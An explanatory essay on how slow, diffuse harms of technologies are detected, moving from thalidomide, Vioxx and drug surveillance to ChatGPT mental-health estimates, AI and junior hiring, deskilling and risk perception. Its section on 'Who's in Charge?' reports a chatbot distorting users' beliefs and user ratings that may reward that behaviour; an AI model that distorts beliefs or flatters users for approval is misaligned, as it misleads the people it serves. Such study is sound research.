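The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. Some of their babies were born with severely shortened or missing limbs, a defect most doctors had never seen. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz, who had been questioning mothers, warned the company, which withdrew the drug from the German market within two weeks. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

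It took four years to recognize that thalidomide caused birth defects, even though the signal was strong. Individual doctors saw only a case or two, West Germany had no national register of birth defects, and some people blamed fallout from nuclear tests. A small increase in a common defect would have been harder to detect. About 1 baby in 100 is born with a heart defect, and if thalidomide had only raised that rate by a tenth, doctors might still be unaware of the harm and prescribing it for nausea.

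Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from May 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take drugs for arthritis. In a trial published in 2000, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 4 on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. A later trial of 2,586 people, testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, compared it with a placebo. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those on Vioxx and 26 among those on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

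David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and colleagues later studied 1.4 million members of a large health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is about ten times the number of babies harmed by thalidomide, but cardiologists could not tell which heart attacks the drug had caused.

Statistical difficulty does not excuse all of that delay. The relative risk was closer to 2 than to 1.1, and Peter Jüni and colleagues showed in 2004 that combining the existing trials at the end of 2000 would have revealed more than twice the normal rate of heart attacks. The evidence was spread over several studies, and nobody with the power to act had publicly combined the results.

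### What OpenAI's percentages measure

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could also add a little to a common problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
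| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) multiplied the share of users who discuss suicide by more than 800 million weekly users to get over a million people. The same calculation gives about 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

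OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that they might change materially. It worried mainly about false positives, which are a serious problem when measuring anything rare. Suppose, with invented error rates, that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis, and that the detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the reported share would be 0.16%, more than double the true 0.07%.

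Even a perfect detector would not show whether ChatGPT causes harm. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Some of them would talk to a chatbot about it even if the chatbot had no effect on them, and some may be better off for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports experts' concern that chatbots can encourage dependency and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, especially in people with a history of mental illness. This is plausible, but a single week's percentages are almost no evidence for or against it. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, complained in the New York Times that the company had not released the rates for earlier months, which would have shown whether things were getting worse.

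OpenAI estimated that its updated ChatGPT model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines, but it did not report how users fared afterwards. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which were acceptable.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that emerges gradually over one or several conversations. ChatGPT can now keep short notes on earlier warning signs for a limited time. OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which it called "acute scenarios", and gave no new weekly shares. The post did not cover emotional reliance, which OpenAI had added to its standard safety tests the previous autumn.

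A study would have to be enormous to detect a small effect of chatbot use on suicide. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If regular chatbot use raised that rate by a tenth, researchers would need to follow nearly 12 million users and 12 million comparable non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Nobody has shown that such an increase exists. But if 100 million people used chatbots regularly, an increase of that size would mean about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and a study of a million people would probably miss it.

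### AI, remote work and first jobs

Employment is much easier to count because payroll firms record every worker every month. With millions of records, chance matters less, and the difficulty is working out the cause.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, an American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and split them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, which arose mainly because firms hired fewer young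 people rather than dismissing more.

Overall employment figures hardly show this, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that firms prefer experienced staff mostly because of remote work, not AI, since remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and train. The occupations exposed to AI also tend to be the ones exposed to remote work. The correlation between the two exposures is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

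Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI alone, higher exposure predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers by 2025. Remote work alone predicted a fall of about the same size. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had adopted more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

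The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed in the pandemic and had only returned to their old position by November 2022. They then kept falling for more than three years.

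The Stanford economists also tried to allow for other causes. The table shows their estimates of how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed.

| What the estimate allows for | Relative change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
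| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

In these data, remote work explains little, while education explains about half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' job prospects. Alternatively, they say, AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

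In the last row, the statistical margin around −8.0 runs from about −19 to +3, so the estimate is compatible with both no effect and the whole of the original gap. Sampling more workers would not narrow this range much, because exposure is defined by occupation and the estimate compares only 608 occupations. Separating two causes with a correlation of 0.77 takes roughly two and a half times as many occupations as measuring one alone with the same precision.

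Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. So the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler worked out seniority from online profiles and job titles, while Brynjolfsson's group used workers' ages. Brynjolfsson's group also has good evidence from jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Among these jobs, too, young people's employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher.

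The payroll data may exaggerate the gap, though. They show a difference of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths. A large government survey found a difference of 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, a comparable period, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Other studies in 2026 divide in much the same way:

- In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*.
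- In Germany, the ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs, as Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports. The same article describes an analysis by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found that hiring in jobs with heavy AI use had slowed about equally for younger and older workers.
- Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggests that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in American youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).
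- The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, with no consistent penalty in those exposed to AI (Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026)).

Eurofound's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Its young workers were aged 15 to 29, and such a wide age band could hide a loss among the youngest, since in the American payroll data the gap is about 5 points and not significant at ages 26 to 30. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports on a paper that found "little direct evidence" of AI raising graduate unemployment. In that paper, the most exposed jobs had moved in the direction expected if AI were doing damage, but the change was not statistically significant, as in the invented example with 110 cases.

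Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, notes that employment rates since December 2019 have fallen slightly more for young people without degrees than for young graduates. This also complicates the claim that AI is taking graduates' jobs, because young people without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Remote work probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, and AI could account for anything from very little to most of the gap in exposed jobs.

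### Looking for harm in whole populations

After thalidomide, governments set up schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme of 1964. These schemes work well for rare and striking injuries but badly for a drug like Vioxx, because doctors report only what they suspect, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm.

The alternative is active surveillance, in which investigators search the medical records of a whole population, compare people who had a treatment with people who did not, and repeat the comparison as records come in. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has done this for vaccines since 1990 with the Vaccine Safety Datalink. After the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system covering the records of 100 million people, which became Sentinel.

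In 2008 the vaccine system detected a small increase in a common problem. Its weekly checks suggested that toddlers who received a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had more fever-related seizures than those who got two separate injections on the same day. The difference was about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. A few per cent of all young children have such a seizure at some point, so no family doctor could have noticed the increase. Officials stopped recommending the combined vaccine over separate injections.

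Surveillance can also correct a false alarm. When the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 its analysts searched the records and found that new users bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. A larger study in 2014 found more stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran, but fewer strokes and deaths. Danish researchers tested the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism by following 657,461 children through national registers. They reported in 2019 that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism.

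Analysts who use these systems to test 1,000 combinations of drug and illness at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about 50 false signals, so they need a stricter threshold and follow-up studies. Because American patients often change insurers, it is hard to follow anyone for decades, and most of these systems would miss a harm as slow as mesothelioma.

People also have to decide how strong a signal must be before they act on it. Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, recalls that in 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill would accept relatively slight evidence for withdrawing a pill for pregnant women and fair evidence for replacing a possibly carcinogenic oil at work, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking or foods they like. Hill required stronger evidence when a mistaken restriction would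 do more harm.

Proposals to do something similar for AI are at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with cautious, staged rollout as in clinical trials. It also calls for monitoring during use to identify vulnerable people. A trial would provide the comparison group that OpenAI's percentages lack, but a trial small enough to be practical would still miss a weak effect on a rare outcome.

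The labour market already has something closer to surveillance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) describes a public dashboard where Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month. By the same measure, the employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. National employment totals did not show this change, though the monthly tracking did not establish its cause.

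Records of who uses AI would help researchers tell whether it caused a change. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records of earnings and hours and, as Lambert and Schindler note, found little effect two years after ChatGPT's release. No published study has linked chatbot use to medical records on anything like the scale needed. OpenAI has records of who uses ChatGPT and how much, while hospitals and registries record who falls ill. Linking the two would require users' consent or a law, along with strong protection for some of the most private information people have.

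## Changes in habits, skills, institutions and values

People can agree about some effects of a technology and still disagree about whether they are harmful, whereas nobody disputed that the heart attacks linked to Vioxx were harmful. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato warned that writing would weaken people's memories and make them seem wiser than they were. He was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, but few of his readers now regard that as a loss.

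### Hard and soft impacts

In 2012 Tsjalling Swierstra, a Dutch philosopher, and Hedwig te Molder, who studies how people talk about science, called such effects soft impacts. Swierstra developed the idea in a 2015 article, arguing that officials and companies accept responsibility for an effect when almost everyone agrees that it is harmful, it can be measured, and the technology directly caused it. An effect that meets all three conditions is a hard impact. The distinction is one of degree, and an effect can be hard in one respect and soft in another.

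If people disagree about whether an effect is bad, officials treat it as a matter of private taste. If nobody can put a number on it, officials can't include it in a comparison of costs and benefits. If users help cause it, the maker can blame them, and no regulator can order anyone to put it right. Swierstra calls these neglected effects "orphan impacts" because nobody has to answer for them.

| Effect | Do people agree it is harmful? | Can anyone measure it? | Did the technology clearly cause it? |
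|---|---|---|---|
| Burns from early X-ray machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's loss of IQ from leaded petrol, as it stood in 1925 | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| Spread of genetically modified plants in the wild | No | Yes | Yes |
| Playing violent video games all day | Largely | Partly | Disputed, since the player chooses to play |
| Shallower thinking from using the internet | No | Hardly | No |

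The last three rows adapt Swierstra's examples. The second row shows how these harms differ from most of the slow harms in the earlier cases. Nobody in 1925 doubted that lead poisoning was bad, so better instruments and longer studies could eventually settle the matter, but they can't settle whether a change in how people think or make friends is for the worse.

Swierstra says the three conditions follow from how liberal societies learned to live with disagreement. After the religious wars of the sixteenth century, they kept the peace by binding everyone to a few rules, such as not hurting others, and otherwise letting each person decide how to live. The philosopher John Stuart Mill turned this into the harm principle, under which the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Such societies also trust numbers and tend to see technologies as neutral tools, which puts the responsibility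 on whoever uses them.

In Swierstra's view, the conditions are not neutral. Powerful officials and companies use them to decide what they will answer for, and those decisions change over time. Engineers once took the complaint that a food was "unnatural" seriously and paid little attention to sustainability, and they now do the reverse. Swierstra hypothesizes that there will be more disputes of this kind as people grow richer and devices reach further into private life.

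### When a technology changes the standard

A technology can also change the values people use to judge it. Swierstra calls this techno-moral change, and his main example is contraception. By the standards of the 1950s, condoms and the contraceptive pill looked suspect because they let women have sex outside marriage without risking a publicly shameful pregnancy. Pessimists predicted, largely correctly, that these technologies would undermine chastity and men's authority over women, but most people in Western countries now call that change emancipation.

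An assessor using the standards of 1955 would have counted the change as a harm, while an assessor today would count it as a benefit. Neither standard is neutral, because the pill helped to form today's and the older one took shape when sex carried a high risk of pregnancy. Swierstra warns against automatically preferring either present morals (moral presentism) or future ones (moral futurism).

A technology can change morals by changing what people can see or do. Television made distant suffering visible, while bombing keeps victims out of sight of the people who drop the bombs. When a new technique can prevent a misfortune, people may start to see that misfortune as an injustice and blame those who let it happen.

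Techno-moral change, in which a technology alters people's values, makes slow harms harder to recognise afterwards. The fisheries scientists Pauly described did not know how many fish there had once been, but people whose values have changed may know exactly what they gave up and no longer mind. Their indifference could mean that the original worry was mistaken, or that the technology has weakened their ability to recognise it as a loss, and asking them will not show which.

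Swierstra recommends judging such cases by comparing present morals with imagined future ones and learning from the conflict, much as parents keep renegotiating the rules with an adolescent. He rejects the search for a timeless principle that would settle them. His approach is sensible for a society that can keep adjusting, but it gives less help to an official who has to approve or refuse a product.

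### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

A well-known case of a tool upsetting a society's institutions is the arrival of steel axes among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp lived among them in the 1930s and described the case in *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952).

Yir Yoront men made the stone axes. They traded spears tipped with stingray barbs for the stone, which came through a chain of trading partners from quarries hundreds of miles to the south. Women used the axes more than men did, mostly to cut firewood, but had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative. An Anglican mission that opened in 1915 gave steel axes to women and young men as well as to older men. Some older men distrusted the mission and kept away, and ended up borrowing axes from women and boys.

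Sharp thought the effects spread much further. Men needed their trading partners less, so the yearly ceremonies where partners met became less important. The clans' myths explained the origin of every important object except the steel axe. He described the people's system of beliefs as close to collapse.

The sociologist Everett Rogers made the case famous in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), using it to show that an innovation can have consequences that are undesirable, indirect and unanticipated. In his account, the missionaries understood what an axe was for but not what it meant to the people who owned and borrowed it.

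Sharp's evidence that steel axes caused the collapse he described is weak. The mission also brought new food, clothing, schooling and religion, and cattle drovers had killed about thirty people in the area in 1864. Sharp's evidence doesn't separate the effect of the axes from the effects of everything else. John Taylor, an anthropologist who returned to the region decades later, disputed Sharp's explanation in a follow-up study. The explanation also depends on Yir Yoront society having hardly changed before the missionaries arrived.

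The harm is also open to dispute. A wife who owned an axe no longer had to ask her husband for one. Sharp described this mainly as a loss of order, and it was certainly a loss for older men, but a reader today could describe it as Swierstra describes the pill. The case is still good evidence for Rogers's narrower point. A missionary who had asked who lent axes to whom could have foreseen the change in authority, whether or not it was harmful.

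### Skills with and without AI

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, is a soft impact that researchers can partly measure. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen, and a review of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the rate by about 8 percentage points.

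*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the centres switched AI on or off according to the date. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 28 years on average.

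In the later period, doctors using AI had a detection rate of 25.3%. A trial comparing the two groups in that period would have found that AI raised detection by about 3 points. But 25.3% is about 3 points below the rate before the software arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the software made doctors worse at working without it, that damage would appear in a trial as a benefit of the software, just as harm to non-users appeared in the earlier model as a benefit to users. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the good results in earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in those trials had already been using AI.

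Several things besides AI could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Zhou points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Busier doctors might have looked more quickly and missed more.

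A Japanese team led by Okumura found no such decline over three years at one centre, according to *Endoscopy*'s editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The team analysed more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. The team included developers of the software, and one centre may be unusual. The Japanese study is still better evidence about lasting change because it is much longer. The Polish study covers only three months after the software arrived, and cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered if the centres had removed it.

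*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that people who use AI become less capable without it as "one contested observational study", a precedent from aviation and some small studies. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing faults. If something similar happens with AI, a test of routine work might miss the loss.

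Researchers have better evidence about people who are still learning, because they can randomly assign who gets AI. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor version that guided students in steps removed most of the harm. The same paper also describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

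Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to work out the cause of a problem did no worse when answering questions about it without AI, and those with less education did slightly better. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could solve a new one. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical test without AI, a fairly large gain.

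Comparing AI users with non-users can also mislead when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Most of these trials are too short to show lasting change. One in the review gave students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and 20 minutes of practice, and another ran for eight weeks in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), by contrast, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to the teams for two elite contests. The programmers were not assigned to use AI, so the difference may be due to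 the programmers themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use contain millions of observations but usually no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning are small.

Even a lasting loss of skill would not by itself show that harm had occurred. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook deskilling as a risk of AI, distinguishes losing the ability to work without AI from losing control over one's skills and losing the meaning people find in mastering something. A test can measure the first loss, but how much the other two matter depends on what a person wants from their work.

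### Handing judgement to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their judgements or actions do not fit their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered by that loss.

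The researchers could not see users' values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models read each conversation and rated the potential for three harms: Claude distorting the user's view of reality, the user handing over moral judgements, and the user handing over personal decisions. The most common severe rating was for distorting reality, at 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

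Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them.

The researchers calculate that a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The figure depends on how well the models rate rare events. Their ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that rated everything "mild" would have been within one level for every conversation that the humans did not call severe. As with OpenAI's weekly percentages, a small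 rate of false positives could account for much of the total.

A single conversation also cannot show whether a user changed permanently. The user may recover the next day, or may return every day and become less and less able to decide alone. The study also has no comparison with what the same people would have done without Claude, and some would have asked a fortune-teller or a domineering friend. In separate data from users who rated their conversations, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and note that the mix of users sending ratings may have changed.

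Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation, that many people simply want to defer to someone else.

### Whether to leave these effects out

That possibility is part of a reasonable case for leaving soft impacts out of official assessments. Adults who choose to ask a chatbot what to say to a partner may know better than a regulator what they want from the relationship. People disagree about what a good life is, so an official who ruled on such effects would be imposing one group's answer on everyone. For example, many governments have treated homosexuality as a grave public harm, and some still do. Worries about new media, from radio serials onwards, have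 also often faded without anyone showing that the harm was real.

Swierstra replies that a technology's effects stop being private once it is everywhere. The internet spread through individual choices, but few people can now realistically do without it. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok had also chosen to use it. Choice is also a weaker defence when users cannot see the effect, as with those who adopted false beliefs with Claude's help and never doubted them.

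Leaving soft impacts out of an assessment biases it. Swierstra notes that developers raise money and political support with visions of the future that are often as hard to measure as the harms people fear. An assessment that counts bringing people together as a benefit of a social network should also consider whether the network makes them lonely.

The liberal case against banning or punishing soft impacts is strong, but the case against studying them is much weaker. A hospital that records how many adenomas its doctors find without AI is not judging anyone's way of life. Choosing what to record can still imply a judgement, as a survey of lost chastity among users of the pill would have done. Assessors can reduce this problem by letting people with opposing values help choose the measures, and by recording gains as well as losses.

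### Anticipating changes in values

For hard impacts, an assessor can multiply probability by damage. Swierstra argues that soft impacts need stories, because they are changes in practices such as nursing or raising children, and people respond to them in different ways. He developed techno-moral scenarios for this purpose with Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding. Scenario writers first describe current practices and the morals within them. They then work out what controversies the technology could provoke, using a catalogue of arguments that recur in debates about new technologies. Finally, they judge how people could plausibly settle each controversy, and the outcome becomes the starting point for the next round.

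The first step, describing the practice, is hard because people rarely notice their own norms until something disturbs them. When Swierstra asks students to write down the norms they follow in class, they list the ones that people break, such as turning off their phones. He concludes that nobody can describe a practice completely before imagining the technology that would upset it, so the writers have to alternate between describing the practice and imagining the technology.

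Cross-impact balances, a method that combines expert judgement with calculation, can search many more futures than a few writers could. In *Exploring value change*, de Wildt and Schweizer (2022) applied it to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. With an expert, they chose ten factors, including how much people care about privacy and how strictly governments enforce privacy law, and gave each factor two or three states. They then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors.

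A computer checks every combination for consistency. Suppose weak enforcement scores +2 for high concern about privacy and −2 for low concern, while friends' acceptance of the device scores −1 for high concern and +1 for low. The totals are +1 for high concern and −1 for low, so the computer discards any scenario that combines weak enforcement and acceptance with low concern. It keeps a scenario only if every factor in it passes the same test.

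De Wildt and Schweizer's analysis reduced 5,184 combinations to 12. In six, governments enforced privacy law at least moderately and privacy became less of a concern. In the other six, enforcement was weak and privacy remained a major concern. They treat a value as important when many problems involve it, so low concern could mean that the law had solved the problems or that people had stopped minding them. Someone judging the technology would want to know which, but the scores do not distinguish the two.

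De Wildt and Schweizer say that the method does not predict the future and cannot find a value that was missing from the original list. A scenario counts as consistent if it fits the expert's scores, which may be wrong. Swierstra likewise says that his scenarios explore what is plausible and do not predict. Even so, scenarios prepare people for a change only if something like it appears in them. Nobody appears to have systematically checked either method against later events, as Pool did for predictions about the telephone.

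At least one techno-moral scenario can now be checked against events. In 2009 Swierstra, Boenink and Stemerding published a scenario about a pill for obesity. Millions of people have since started taking effective weight-loss drugs, so a researcher could compare the arguments over blame, willpower and the right to treatment with those in the scenario. A fair test would also count any predicted controversies that never took place.

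## What draws attention and who has a duty to look

Scenarios, community trials and disease registries cost money, so someone first has to decide that a possible harm is worth examining. That decision depends partly on what people worry about and partly on who would be held responsible for the harm.

### What people think kills them

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested how well Americans know how common different causes of death are. It covered 41 causes, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. In one experiment, the researchers told volunteers that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the other 40 causes. The table shows some of their estimates as geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of wild guesses.

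| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

The volunteers generally guessed too high for rare causes of death and too low for common ones. Even allowing for that, they overestimated sensational causes such as floods and homicide and underestimated less dramatic ones such as asthma, diabetes and stroke.

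The researchers suspected that the news was partly responsible. They counted the deaths reported in the local daily paper on 184 days of 1975 and found 278 homicides but only 29 suicides, although suicide killed more people. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed twice as many people as homicide. When the researchers warned another group of volunteers that vivid or heavily publicised events could mislead them, the group's answers were no better.

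Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) found a similar result when it compared 15 causes of death, which accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

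Newspapers have good reasons not to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a toll that repeats daily is not news. Death counts also give the heart failure of an 85-year-old the same weight as the murder of a 20-year-old. Counting years of life lost instead would narrow the gap between coverage and deaths, but a large gap would remain.

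It is much less certain whether biased news gives people wrong ideas about what kills them. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data along with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American volunteers of the 1970s overestimated them. The combined data were about seven times more likely if people misjudge dramatic and quiet causes equally than if they don't. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends, relatives and acquaintances more closely than the deaths reported in the news.

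Pachur compared rankings, so his method could miss errors in the size of people's estimates, such as the estimate of 2,138 deaths from diabetes. He also allows that the news may influence how much people worry. Judging risks by what happens to acquaintances also doesn't help people notice a slow harm. Someone in 2003 might have known three people who had had heart attacks without being able to tell whether Vioxx had caused any of them.

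### Dread

Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 team, summarised a decade of research on worry in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups, including students, members of the League of Women Voters and professional risk assessors, to rank the risk of 30 activities and technologies, such as nuclear power, handguns, bicycles and food colouring. The groups also rated each item on nine characteristics, including whether those exposed had chosen the risk, whether it was new, whether its effects were immediate, and whether it killed people one at a time or many at once.

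Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a technique for finding the few scales that underlie many ratings, reduced them to two scales. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people think it is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on "unknown" if they think it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects.

The dread scale predicted fairly well how risky the public thought something was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The scale for how unknown a risk seemed predicted much less. Experts' rankings followed annual deaths more closely and had little to do with either scale. The League members ranked nuclear power first out of 30 and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

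A harm that appears late and kills people one at a time tends to score low on dread, the quality that makes the public demand action, because its victims are scattered. The delay raises its score on the unknown scale, but that scale has less influence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares two ways of making electricity. The 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer, though some estimates are several times higher. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, but people don't generally remember either year as a disaster.

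But people can dread slow harms too. Pesticides scored fairly high on both scales, and cancer frightens people however long it takes to develop. In the 1980s, Kates reported that polls consistently found that about two-thirds of Americans were concerned about air and water pollution.

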